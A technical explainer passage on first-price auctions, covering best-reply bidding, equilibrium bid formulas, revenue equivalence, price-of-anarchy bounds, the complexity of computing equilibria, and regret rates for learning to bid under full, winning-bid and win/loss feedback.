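Achddou and colleagues use a similar two-point example and picture the payoff as the area of a rectangle with width v − b and height F(b). A higher bid makes the rectangle taller but narrower, and two quite different rectangles can have the same area. If we smooth the steps so that m clusters closely around 0.2 and 0.5, the payoff still has two peaks with a dip between them. The first-order condition holds at the bottom of the dip as well as at the peaks, so a program has to compare the payoffs at all the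 solutions.

As v rises, the best bid can jump up but never falls. This is because raising v by d raises the average payoff of each bid b by d × F(b), which is at least as large for a higher bid as for a lower one.

The best bid has no jumps if F is strictly log-concave, meaning that F(b)/f(b) rises with b, because b + F(b)/f(b) then equals v at only one bid. Achddou and colleagues also prove that, for smooth F of this kind, a one-dollar rise in value raises the best bid by at most a dollar. The bidder's chance of winning with her best bid is at least 1/e (about 37%) of her chance if she bid v.

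### When the rivals are working out their bids too

This calculation takes F as given, but F comes from the rivals' bids, and the rivals may be doing the same calculation about her. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each bidder's bidding rule is a best reply to the others' rules.

Suppose n bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them know this. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, find the equilibrium for two bidders by guessing its form and then checking the guess. The same method works for n. Guess that everyone uses one rule β, under which a higher value always means a higher bid. Now let a bidder with value v bid as though her value were z. She wins if all n − 1 rivals have values below z, which has probability zⁿ⁻¹, so she earns

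(v − β(z)) × zⁿ⁻¹

on average. If β is an equilibrium rule, she can't gain by pretending, so this expression must be largest at z = v. Setting its derivative there to zero gives

d/dv [β(v) × vⁿ⁻¹] = (n − 1) × vⁿ⁻¹.

Integrating from 0 gives β(v) × vⁿ⁻¹ = (n − 1)vⁿ/n, and therefore

β(v) = (n − 1)v/n.

With one rival she bids half her value, with four rivals 80% of it, and with nine rivals 90%. With this β, her payoff from bidding as if her value were z rises until z reaches v and then falls, which confirms the guess. If the rivals bid this way, F(b) is proportional to bⁿ⁻¹, so F(b)/f(b) = b/(n − 1). The first-order condition is then b = v − b/(n − 1), which again gives b = (n − 1)v/n.

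For other distributions, let G(x) be the chance that all the rivals have values below x. The same steps lead to

β(v) = v − (∫₀ᵛ G(x) dx) / G(v).

Suppose there are two bidders and each has a value below x with probability x², so that high values are more common than in the uniform case. Then G(x) = x², and a bidder with value v shades by v/3 and bids 2v/3. In the uniform case, the same bidder bids v/2.

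Nedelec and colleagues interpret β(v) as the average of the highest rival value, given that this value is below v. In a first-price equilibrium, a bidder with value v therefore bids the average price she would pay if she won a truthful second-price auction.

### Why the seller earns the same on average

The seller's expected revenue is therefore the same in both formats. With n uniform values, the highest averages n/(n + 1). A first-price seller receives (n − 1)/n of the highest value, or (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. A second-price seller receives the second-highest value, which has the same average.

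| Bidders | Each bids at first price | Average highest value | Average first-price revenue | Average second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | v/2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 4v/5 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 9v/10 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

First-price and second-price auctions can bring in quite different revenue in any one sale. If two bidders have values of 0.9 and 0.3, the seller gets 0.45 in a first-price auction and 0.3 in a second-price auction. If the values are 0.9 and 0.8, first-price revenue is still 0.45, but second-price revenue is 0.8.

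The uniform case is one instance of the revenue equivalence theorem. If a bidder's value rises by a small amount d, she can keep the same bid and earn d more each time she wins. Changing the bid would add almost nothing, because it was already optimal. Her expected profit therefore grows with her value v at a rate equal to her chance of winning, whatever the payment rule. If the bidder with the highest value always wins, that chance is G(v) in every format. A bidder with value zero makes no profit in any format, so expected profits at every other value are also the same across formats, and so are expected payments.

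In Nedelec and colleagues' version, the theorem covers auctions in which the highest bid wins and a winning bid of zero costs nothing. Bidders must maximise expected profit, have values drawn independently from the same distribution, and all use the same bidding rule, with higher values leading to higher bids. In the pathological second-price equilibrium where Bob bids 20 and Ann bids 0, the seller earns nothing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Ann and Bob use different rules.

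The theorem compares equilibria, so it doesn't predict what happens just after an exchange changes its rules. If two bidders with uniform values kept bidding their values in a first-price auction, the seller's average revenue would double, from 0.333 to 0.667. Achddou and colleagues write that sellers of online advertising benefited this way.

### When the bidders differ

Real bidders rarely have the same distribution of values. A large retailer may usually value an advertising slot more than a small one, and both may know it. Roughgarden and colleagues take an example from Vickrey in which a weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder's is uniform between 0 and 2. In equilibrium they bid

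- weak bidder: (4/3v) × (1 − √(1 − 3v²/4))
- strong bidder: (4/3v) × (√(1 + 3v²/4) − 1).

The weak bidder faces stiffer competition, so she shades her bid less than the strong bidder does. She bids 0.667 when her value is 1. The strong bidder bids only 0.568 when his value is 1.5, and he doesn't reach 0.667 until his value is 2. A weak bidder with a value of 1 therefore beats a strong bidder with a value of 1.9. In a second-price auction, both would bid their values and she would lose.

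By these formulas, the weak bidder beats a strong bidder with a higher value in one auction out of twelve. The winner's value averages about 98% of the highest value, so the mistakes are mostly small. Revenue equivalence also fails, since the seller earns 0.459 on average in the first-price auction and 0.417 in the second-price auction. Nedelec and colleagues point out that in other asymmetric cases the second-price auction brings in more.

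Small changes in the values can also change the kind of equilibrium. In *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, Jin and Lu (2022) give Alice a fixed value of 2 and Bob a uniform value between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, Alice always bids 1 and always wins. If her value is 1 instead, she has to randomise, because if she always made the same bid, Bob could bid just above it whenever his value was higher. In the equilibrium they describe, Bob bids 2/3 when his value is 3/4, and he beats Alice about 55% of the time.

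### How much value an equilibrium can lose

Economists measure this loss by dividing the winner's average value for the item by the average highest value among the bidders. They call the lowest such ratio over all equilibria the price of anarchy.

Roughgarden and colleagues give a short proof that the ratio is at least one half. Suppose every bidder considered bidding half her value. The bidder with the highest value, v, would either win and make v/2, or lose because the winning bid was above v/2. Either way, her profit from this bid plus the original winning bid is at least v/2. The other bidders can't lose money by bidding half their values. In equilibrium, nobody would do better on average by switching to half her value, so the bidders' actual profits plus the seller's revenue, which together equal the item's value to the winner, must average at least half the highest value.

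A more careful choice of alternative bid raises the bound to 1 − 1/e, about 63%. Jin and Lu prove that the exact worst case is 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%, if values are independent, even when they come from different distributions. Their result covers every Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a single-item auction with any number of bidders. They also construct auctions that come arbitrarily close to this figure, so it cannot be improved without further assumptions. In these auctions, one bidder always has a value of 1 and faces many rivals whose values never exceed about 0.73. Each rival rarely wins, but together they win often enough to cause the loss.

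When values are correlated, only the 63% guarantee still applies. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, improve on it for auctions with strong competition at the top. They study markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The guarantee rises to 82% if at least two bidders always value the prompt at no less than half the average highest value, but this condition must hold every time. If two bidders reach 90% of the average highest value only nine times in ten, the guarantee stays at 63%. With four such bidders, it is 74%.

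### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

Vickrey's pair of formulas for unequal bidders is a lucky case. With independent values, F is the product of the rivals' bid distributions, so each bidder's first-order condition involves the rules of all the others. Together these conditions form a system of differential equations, which Roughgarden and colleagues say has no closed-form solution in most cases. Numerical methods struggle too, because the solutions are unstable near the edge of the range of bids. (Going from bid distributions back to values is much easier, and Jin and Lu's proof relies on it.)

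Computer scientists have asked whether any algorithm could find an equilibrium quickly. Most of their negative results show that the problem is PPAD-complete, or as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and most researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists for that. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium with a fixed error is PPAD-complete in auctions with continuous, independent values, a finite list of allowed bids and random tie-breaking. Finding an exact one is complete for FIXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be irrational numbers. But the proof assumes subjective beliefs, so Ann and Bob may disagree about how Carol's values are distributed.

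In *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, Chen and Peng (2023) assume that all bidders share the same beliefs. They still prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, but only when the allowed error shrinks as the number of bidders grows and the problem includes a special rule for breaking two-way and three-way ties. For ordinary random tie-breaking, they give an algorithm that is efficient for any fixed accuracy, though its running time can grow very fast as the required accuracy increases.

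When values as well as bids come from a finite list, there may be no equilibrium without randomised bids. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024) shows that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete under subjective beliefs. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, prove that this decision problem is NP-hard when bidders have the same beliefs but their values are correlated. An equilibrium with randomised bids always exists in that setting, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, show that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete when only three bids are allowed.

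If all the values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the problem is easy. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for both finite and continuous sets of bids. The finite case needed a new method because the integral formula assumes any bid is possible.

That leaves the textbook case, in which bidders' values are drawn independently from different distributions that everyone knows, and ties are broken at random. Chen, Chen and colleagues described its complexity as "wide open" in October 2026.

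Equilibria are not always easier to compute in second-price auctions than in first-price auctions. Shimizu (2026) proves in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* that computing an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in three second-price models where bidders have budgets or need a minimum return. But when first-price bidders with budgets scale all their values by a pacing multiplier, an efficient algorithm finds the equilibrium multipliers.

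### Which calculation to use

A bidder with plenty of data on competing bids should estimate F and choose her best reply to it. She doesn't need to know how many rivals she has, what the item is worth to them or whether they are bidding sensibly. This method requires that F stay the same from the auctions she learned from to the ones she will enter, and that her own bids not change it. For a given v, m must also be independent of what the item turns out to be worth. Achddou and colleagues think a stable F is a reasonable approximation in online advertising, where many buyers rarely change their bids and each takes part in only a fraction of the auctions.

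The equilibrium formula is for cases without data on past bids, such as a one-off sale of land or the first auctions in a new market. It also helps a seller predict how bidders will respond to a change of rules, since past bids were made under the old ones. However, it requires the number of bidders and the distribution of their values, and it assumes that every other bidder has solved the same problem. Repeated play may bring bidders closer to equilibrium. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, prove a result of this kind for one learning method when values are fixed and known.

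In the uniform example, the assumption about what share of their values rivals bid matters less than the assumption about the number of bidders. If the rivals all bid some other fixed share, even their full values, the best reply is still (n − 1)v/n, unless a lower bid already wins every time. But suppose ten firms register for an auction and only two bid. One bidder has a value of 0.6 and uses n = 10 in the formula, so she bids 0.54. Her rival knows there are only two bidders and bids half its value. She always wins, and makes 0.06. If she had bid 0.3, she would have won 60% of the time and made 0.18 on average, three times as much. She could have arrived at 0.3 from a record of past competing bids, without counting the bidders.

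## Learning the competition when you know your own value

A bidder who knows her value before each auction has nothing to learn at second price. Bidding v from the start gives her zero regret, even against someone who foresaw every competing bid. At first price, the same bidder has to learn F, and she loses money while she learns. In the worst case her regret grows at least like √T, even if the exchange shows her every competing bid. (An advertiser who discovers what a slot is worth only by winning it has a harder problem, with different rates.)

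### Full feedback needs no experiments

Suppose the competing bids are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the exchange publishes m after every auction. The bidder can estimate F from past competing bids, as UCBid1+ does, and choose her best reply to that estimate. She doesn't need to experiment, because she sees the same m whatever she bids. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* notes that this simple method achieves the best possible rate.

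After t auctions, her estimate is typically within about 1/√t of F at all bids simultaneously. Her bid earns less than the best one by at most about twice that error, so her losses over T auctions add up to at most a constant multiple of √T. If values are between 0 and 1, her expected regret over a million auctions is at most about 5,000, or 0.005 per auction, by a standard inequality for estimated distributions. Her values can come in any order, provided they are independent of m, because the same estimate of F works for every value.

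The earlier example of a bidder with a value of 0.8 who faces a competing bid of either 0.2 or 0.5 shows why no method can beat √T. If the two competing bids are equally likely, she does equally well by matching either one. If 0.2 has probability ½ + d, the low bid earns 0.6d more on average than the high one, and if it has probability ½ − d, the low bid earns 0.6d less. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 1/d² auctions. When d is 1/√T, that is the whole series, so in at least one of the cases she makes the wrong bid in a large share of the auctions. Each wrong bid loses her 0.6/√T on average, so her total loss is a multiple of √T.

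### A win hides the competing bid

Under winning-bid feedback, the bidder sees m only when she loses. Keep the value at 0.8, and let m be 0.2 in 70% of auctions and 0.5 in the rest. A bid of 0.2 earns 0.42 on average, and a bid of 0.5 earns 0.3. A bidder who starts at 0.5 and stays there wins every auction, so she never sees m. She could give up an average of 0.12 per auction for a million auctions without seeing any evidence that she should bid lower.

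She therefore has to bid low at times in order to learn, which means losing auctions she could have won at a profit. In the simplest plan, explore-then-commit, she bids zero in the first T₀ auctions and sees m each time. She then estimates F from those observations and relies on that estimate for the rest of the series. The exploration costs her up to T₀. Afterwards, an error of order 1/√T₀ costs her up to about T/√T₀ in total. For a million auctions, leaving out constant factors, the trade-off looks like this:

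| Auctions lost on purpose | Cost of exploring | Cost of later errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The two costs balance when T₀ is about T^(2/3), and regret then grows like T^(2/3) as well. (In *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions*, Han and colleagues print T^(1/3) as the best length for the exploration phase. That must be a slip, because the later errors alone would then cost about T^(5/6).)

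### Bidding low enough to learn

Explore-then-commit is wasteful because it explores by bidding zero, which wins nothing, and the bidder rarely needs to bid that low. Han and colleagues reduce regret to about √T, the same rate as with full feedback, by using the result of each bid to learn about other bids.

Each bid shows the bidder the payoff of all higher bids, whether it wins or loses. If she bids 0.3 and wins, she knows that any higher bid would also have won and, because the winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction, would have earned her value minus that bid. If she loses, she sees m and can work out the payoff of every bid.

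A bidder whose value never changes can use this to find her best bid. She starts with a grid of possible bids and always makes the lowest one she hasn't ruled out. That bid reveals what every other remaining bid would have earned, so she can keep a running average of each one's payoff and rule out any whose average is clearly below the best. In the example, she soon rules out the bids below 0.2, which never win, and then bids 0.2. When she wins, she knows what 0.5 would have earned, and when she loses, she learns that m was 0.5. Eventually she rules out 0.5 without ever having bid it. If 0.5 had been the better bid, she would have ruled out 0.2 and moved up to 0.5 permanently.

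After t auctions, every bid left on the list is within about 1/√t of the best, including the one she is making. Her losses over T auctions therefore add up to about √T, as they do with full feedback. The most informative bid is always one that might be the best, so she never has to lose auctions just to gain information.

### Values that vary

If her value changes from one auction to the next, she needs a separate list of bids for each value. The chance that a bid wins doesn't depend on what the item is worth to her, so after bidding in an auction with a value of 0.4, she can also work out what the same bid would have earned at 0.7. The best bid never falls as the value rises, so a bid that is too low for a value of 0.4 is also too low for 0.7. The lowest bid on the list therefore stays the same or rises as the value rises.

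So an auction in which she has a low value is informative about every higher value, because she bid low in it. An auction in which she has a high value may not be informative about lower values. For example, at a value of 0.9 she may bid 0.5 and win without learning whether 0.1 or 0.2 would also have won, and those are the bids that matter when her value is 0.3.

When her values are independent draws from one distribution, this doesn't hurt much. The newest value is equally likely to have any rank among those so far, so it usually has plenty of lower values before it. Han and colleagues prove that the few exceptions add only logarithmic factors, and that regret is at most a constant times √T × (log T)^2.5. They call problems with this structure monotone group contextual bandits, or partially ordered contextual bandits in a later version. A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which the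 learner sees some relevant fact, here her value, before each choice.

Now suppose the values fall steadily over the series. Each new value calls for lower bids than any she has made, and her earlier wins don't show whether those bids would have won. She could prepare by bidding low early on, but she would then lose auctions while her value is high, and the further ahead she prepares, the more she gives up. Han and colleagues build a problem of this kind with T^(1/3) blocks of falling values. They prove that any algorithm relying only on the facts above must have regret of order T^(2/3) on it, no better than explore-then-commit.

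### Interval splitting

What rescues the bidder is that the payoffs of all her bids depend on the same F. A high bid therefore does reveal something about lower bids, though not everything. For any two bids b < b′,

chance that m > b = chance that b < m ≤ b′ + chance that m > b′.

Suppose she has bid 0.3 or less in 100 auctions, and 0.4 or less in 10,000. She wants to estimate the chance that m is above 0.3, which is really 0.50. If she used only the 100 auctions, her standard error would be 0.05. But she can use all 10,000 to estimate the chance that m is above 0.4, which is really 0.46, with a standard error of only 0.005. She then needs the 100 auctions only to estimate the chance that m is between 0.3 and 0.4. That chance is 0.04, and estimates of small probabilities have small standard errors, in this case 0.02. Adding the two estimates gives her the chance that m is above 0.3 with a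 standard error of about 0.02 instead of 0.05.

Han and colleagues apply this splitting to the whole grid of bids. The basic version of their algorithm adds a margin to the estimate of F at each bid, then picks the bid with the highest payoff under those raised estimates. The margin is widest at low bids, where data are scarcest, so it lowers her bid. UCBID's margin was on the value of the item and raised the bid, but both margins move the bid in the direction where the bidder will learn something.

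Her bids depend on the competing bids she has already seen and also affect which ones she sees later, so her data are no longer a simple random sample. The full algorithm deals with this by sorting past auctions into about log₂ T levels, each for estimates of a certain precision. At each level, it calculates how precise the estimates will be before it looks at that level's competing bids. If the estimate for some bid would have too wide a margin of error, she makes that bid and assigns the auction to that level. Otherwise, she drops the poor bids and moves to the next, finer level. With this method, regret is at most a constant times √T × (log T)³ for any sequence of values fixed in advance.

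With the constants that Han and colleagues give, the bound for a million auctions is about 1.7 billion, though the best rule could earn at most a million in total. The bound falls below the number of auctions only when there are around 500 trillion. For a bidder with one unchanging value, their bound for the elimination method is about 440,000 over a million auctions. The inequality that gave 5,000 for full feedback guarantees regret of at most 35,000 for explore-then-commit, whatever the order of the values. These bounds all come from cautious proofs, and algorithms usually do much better. But the √T result describes how regret grows in the long run, and it is no reason to expect interval splitting to do best over a million auctions.

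The result also depends on what the seller reports. According to *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026), the rate falls back to T^(2/3) if the seller enters fake bids that hide the real competing bids from losing bidders.

### Cross-learning when she sees only wins and losses

Under win/loss feedback, the bidder never sees m. If she loses at 0.3, she knows that lower bids would also have lost, but not whether 0.35 would have won.

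The obvious approach is to learn about each combination of value and bid separately. Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues (2018) calculate the regret of this approach in *Contextual Bandits With Cross-Learning*. With C values and K bids on the grid, regret grows like √(CKT), and rounding to the grid adds T/C + T/K. The best choice is to set C and K to about T^(1/4) each, which makes regret grow like T^(3/4).

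This ignores what she learns about other values. If a bid of 0.3 wins when her value is 0.5, she earns 0.2, and she also knows that the same bid would have earned 0.6 at a value of 0.9. Balseiro and colleagues call this cross-learning. In a first-price auction, she can keep one win rate for each bid and use it at every value, because the average payoff of bid b at value v is (v − b) times the win rate of b. The regret then no longer depends on the number of values and becomes √(KT) + T/K. With K at about T^(1/3) bids on the grid, it grows like T^(2/3). For a million auctions, leaving out constants, that is 10,000 instead of 31,600.

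This rate holds when competing bids are independent draws from one distribution, whatever order the values come in. It is also the best possible rate, even for a bidder whose value never changes. Balseiro and colleagues show this using a known result about shops that set prices and see only whether each customer buys. Roughly, if K bids all earn the same except for one that earns 1/K more, the bidder needs about K² trials to notice the difference at a single bid. She has K bids to check, so she needs about K³ auctions. If K is T^(1/3), that is all T auctions, and missing 1/K in each adds up to T^(2/3). Under winning-bid feedback she avoids this because one low bid tests all the higher ones together.

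Cross-learning fails if her rivals tend to bid more when her own value is high. Winning with a bid of 0.3 when her value is 0.5 is then little evidence of how the same bid would do when her value is 0.9. Balseiro and colleagues argue that the link is usually weak in online advertising, where many advertisers base their bids on private browsing data. On data from a first-price ad exchange, their algorithms beat ordinary bandit methods even though values and competing bids were not perfectly independent. They also offer a more cautious algorithm that shares results only among similar values. If the values fall into r separate groups, regret grows by a factor of √r. If the link between value and competition is arbitrary, she can do no better than learn about each value separately.

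### Win/loss feedback against arbitrary rivals

Suppose instead that an adversary fixes all the competing bids in advance, so they follow no distribution, while the bidder's values are still independent draws. Past win rates are then a poor guide, so algorithms choose bids at random according to weights, as WIN-EXP does. But now the bidder sees the result of only the bid she made. To correct for this, the algorithm divides each result by the probability of making that bid, so it multiplies the result of a bid with a 5% chance by 20.

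That chance depends on how often each value comes up, because she bids differently at different values. Balseiro and colleagues reach T^(2/3) if she knows the distribution of her values, but only T^(3/4) if she doesn't. She sees a new value in every auction and could estimate the distribution, but small errors in a small divisor cause large errors in the result. Her past values have also shaped her current bidding rule, so she can't treat them as a fresh sample for judging it.

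*Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions* (Schneider and Zimmert, 2024) gets around both problems and reaches T^(2/3) without knowledge of the distribution. Its algorithm divides the series into blocks and freezes a copy of the bidding rule for each. It uses values that played no part in forming the frozen rule to estimate how often that rule makes each bid. It also discards some results at random so that the chance of using each bid's result stays constant throughout a block. The rate matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so only those factors could be improved. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (April 2026) still gives the optimal rate as T^(3/4), a figure that is out of date.

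The same paper listed winning-bid feedback against arbitrary competing bids as an open case. Three months later, Huang and Huang (2026) covered it with a general theorem in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback*. The theorem applies when each choice reveals the payoffs of certain other choices in every context. Regret then grows like √(αT), where α is the size of the largest set of choices that reveal nothing about one another. Under winning-bid feedback, the lower of any two bids reveals the payoff of the higher, so α is 1. If the bidder rounds values and bids to a fine grid, her regret is about √T, as it is when competing bids come from one distribution. They also wrote the main proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

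All this requires the values to be independent draws. Balseiro and colleagues show that cross-learning may not help at all in the general bandit problem if an adversary chooses both values and payoffs. In their example, each value appears in only one block of the series, and nothing the learner sees before that block helps there.

### Arbitrary values and arbitrary competing bids

With full feedback, the bidder can learn to bid well even when her values and the competing bids are both arbitrary, if she measures her performance against a suitable class of bidding rules. *Learning to Bid Optimally and Efficiently in Adversarial First-price Auctions* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this depends on the class.

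Regret can grow in proportion to T if the class contains every rule from values to bids, because when no value repeats, some rule happens to map each value to exactly the competing bid in that auction. Han and colleagues prove that this can still happen when the class contains only rules under which higher values get higher bids.

In the two-point example, a coin toss sets m at 0.2 or 0.5 in each auction, and all the values lie extremely close to 0.8. The bidder averages about 0.3 whatever she does. After each toss of 0.2, the adversary makes all later values slightly higher than the current one, and after each toss of 0.5, slightly lower. As a result, every value paired with a competing bid of 0.2 is lower than every value paired with 0.5. A rule that bids 0.2 below a cutoff between these two groups and 0.5 above it wins every auction at the lowest possible price and averages 0.45. It satisfies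 the condition that higher values get higher bids, but nobody could have found it beforehand.

Han and colleagues therefore allow only Lipschitz rules with slope at most one. Under these rules, the bid never changes by more than the value does, so it can't jump from 0.2 to 0.5 between two nearly equal values. They achieve regret of order √T against this class, up to logarithmic factors.

The usual method treats each rule as an expert and weights the experts by their past results, much as WIN-EXP weights bids. On a fine grid of Lipschitz rules, this only guarantees losses of order T^(2/3), because the grid contains exponentially many rules. Han and colleagues instead arrange the rules in a tree, from coarse to fine, and learn at each branch which refinement is better. Neighbouring rules can still earn very different amounts, since a bid slightly below m loses the auction. But a bid slightly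 above m overpays only slightly, so each group of refinements contains at least one that is never much worse than the others, which keeps the losses small. A faster version needs about √T steps per auction, or about a thousand when T is a million.

They tested the faster version on three sets of auctions from Verizon Media, where two of the authors worked. It did best on all three sets, while each of the three existing methods they compared it with did well on some of the data and badly on the rest. One of those methods assumed that competing bids were independent draws, which hurt its performance in these markets.

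The slope limit can also reduce her earnings. Suppose m is 0.2 or 0.5 with equal probability, and her value alternates between 0.7 and 0.9. Her best bids are 0.2 at the lower value and 0.5 at the higher, which earn 0.325 on average. No rule in the class can make both bids, because they differ by 0.3 and the values differ by only 0.2. The best Lipschitz rule earns 0.300 on average. A bidder with no regret against this class could still earn 25,000 less over a million auctions than one who estimated F.

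### Competition that changes over time

A fixed rule is also a weak standard when competition shifts. If m is 0.3 for half the series and 0.6 for the other half, a bidder with a constant value of 0.8 who never changes her bid either misses at least half of the sales or pays at least twice what she needs to for half of her purchases. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest possible standard, the best bid in each separate auction, which is m whenever m is below v.

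No algorithm can meet this standard if m jumps about at random, so the guarantee has to depend on how much m moves. Let V be the sum of the absolute changes in m from one auction to the next. With full feedback, Hu and colleagues achieve regret of order √(TV), up to logarithmic factors, even when the bidder's values are arbitrary, and they prove that no algorithm can do better.

A simple rule shows where the rate comes from. The bidder bids the last competing bid plus a small margin d, but never more than v. The margin costs about d per auction, or dT in all. She misses a sale only when m has risen by more than d, which can happen at most V/d times. The total, dT + V/d, is smallest when d is √(V/T), which gives 2√(TV). When m falls, she also overpays by the size of the fall, which adds at most V. This rule requires knowing V in advance, but the algorithm of Hu and colleagues does not. Their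 algorithm uses the previous auction to forecast the next one and corrects itself when the forecast is wrong.

If m drifts once from 0.3 to 0.6 over a million auctions, V is 0.3 and √(TV) is about 550. If m swings from 0.3 to 0.6 and back every day for a hundred days, V is 60 and √(TV) is about 7,700. If m is instead an independent coin toss between 0.2 and 0.5 in each auction, V is about 150,000 and √(TV) is about 387,000, which is more than she could earn at a value of 0.8 by bidding 0.5 every time. In that case she should estimate F rather than follow the last bid.

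Some markets stay still for long periods and then change suddenly. Hu and colleagues show that a bidder in these markets can keep regret to about the number of changes, L, however large each change is. Bidding the last m also does this, since it fails only when m has just changed. Their combined algorithm keeps regret to about the smaller of L and √(TV), without requiring either as an input.

Hu and colleagues find that restarting the expert method of Han and colleagues from time to time doesn't reach the optimal rate. They tested their own methods only on simulated data. Those methods beat the expert method in markets where the rivals were managing budgets, especially when the budgets were tight.

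Often the bidder can see why the competition changes. If it depends on the hour or the website, she can learn a different F for each set of circumstances instead of treating every change as unpredictable. *Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback* (2026) does this for a bidder with a budget and winning-bid feedback.

### Choosing a method

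The table leaves out logarithmic factors. "Arbitrary" values are ones that don't depend on the bidder's own random choices, and a "fixed rule" is a single way of turning values into bids.

| Feedback | Competing bids | Values | Compared with | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Independent draws | Arbitrary | Best bid for each value | √T |
| Full | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Best Lipschitz rule | √T |
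| Full | Total movement V | Arbitrary | Best bid in each auction | √(TV) |
| Full | L sudden changes | Arbitrary | Best bid in each auction | L |
| Winning-bid | Independent draws | Arbitrary | Best bid for each value | √T |
| Winning-bid | Arbitrary, fixed in advance | Independent draws | Best fixed rule | √T |
| Win/loss | Independent draws | Arbitrary | Best bid for each value | T^(2/3) |
| Win/loss | Arbitrary, fixed in advance | Independent draws | Best fixed rule | T^(2/3) |

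A bidder on an exchange that reports the minimum bid to win should start by estimating F from past reports and choosing her best reply. This takes a few lines of code, and under stable competition no method has a better rate. She should also sort the auctions by website and hour, then compute the average change in m from one auction to the next. If the change is tiny, a bid just above the last m will probably earn more. If it is large and F looks different from month to month, she can drop the older data or use the expert method, whose guarantee doesn't need a stable F.

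If the seller publishes only the winning bid, a bidder sees the highest competing bid, m, only when she loses, so she has to make sure she sometimes does. When her value is the same in every auction, the elimination method is easy to run and hard to fault. When her values vary, she should bid low in auctions where the item is worth little to her, since losing an item worth 0.05 costs her at most 0.05 and still shows her m. This works only if m doesn't depend on her value. Interval splitting is for bidders who can't count on having low values early, though in a short series of auctions they may do as well by deliberately losing a few thousand.

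If she sees only whether she won or lost, she should try a coarse grid of bids, about a hundred for a million auctions, and pool the win rates across all her values. Before pooling, she should check whether the same bid wins about as often at high values as at low ones. If it wins less often at high values, her rivals probably want the same items she does, and she should keep separate win rates for separate groups of values. She might also ask the exchange what it would take to get the minimum bid to win, because with that data her regret would grow like √T instead of T^(2/3), which over a million auctions is a factor of ten, ignoring constants.

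## Learning to bid when you see the value only after winning

An advertiser rarely knows what an impression is worth when her software bids for it. She finds out later, from whether the user clicks or buys, and only if her ad ran. In a second-price auction, UCBID learns her average value without using the competing bids. In a first-price auction, she has to learn her value and how others bid at the same time. How fast she learns depends on what the exchange reveals and on whether her value is related to the competing bid.

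### The setting and the rates

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the fullest account of this problem. Each auction has a value vₜ and a competing bid mₜ, both between 0 and 1. The bidder chooses her bid bₜ without seeing either, then receives one of four kinds of feedback: full, transparent, winning-bid or win/loss. Her regret is how much less she earns than the best fixed bid would have earned.

In one version of the problem, the pairs (vₜ, mₜ) are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The two numbers within a pair may still be related, for instance because rivals bid more for users who are likely to buy. In the other version, an adversary fixes all the pairs in advance.

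Either kind of market may also be smooth, which means that values and competing bids are not too concentrated. A distribution of pairs is σ-smooth if the probability of any region of the unit square is at most the region's area divided by σ. With σ = 0.1, a region that covers 1% of the square has probability at most 10%, and a single point has probability zero. A market in which m often equals a fixed price floor is therefore not smooth. The algorithms need only m to be smooth, so values can be all or nothing, as with clicks.

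The table gives the best possible growth of regret, without logarithmic factors.

| Feedback | Independent draws, smooth | Independent draws, any | Adversary, smooth | Adversary, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | √T | √T | √T | T |
| Transparent | √T | √T | √T | T |
| Winning-bid | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T |
| Win/loss | T^(2/3) | T | T^(2/3) | T |

Regret of order T means that the bidder's average shortfall per auction against the best fixed bid may never shrink to zero. The first two rows are identical, so learning the value of the impressions she lost would not improve her rate. Seeing m after a win does improve it, from T^(2/3) to √T.

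### What one bid reveals about the others

A bidder who knows her values reaches √T with winning-bid feedback alone, as the previous section explained. The difference lies in which other bids' payoffs she can work out after each auction:

| | Known value, winning-bid feedback | Unknown value, transparent feedback | Unknown value, winning-bid feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a win at b | b and all higher bids | All bids | b and all higher bids |
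| After a loss at b | All bids | Only bids below m | Only bids below m |

When the bidder knows her value, one low bid lets her work out what every higher bid would have earned, whether it wins or loses. With unknown values and transparent feedback, a high bid usually wins and then shows her both her value v and the highest competing bid m, so she can work out what other bids would have earned. With unknown values and winning-bid feedback, neither approach is enough, because she learns m but not v when a low bid loses, and v but not m when a high bid wins.

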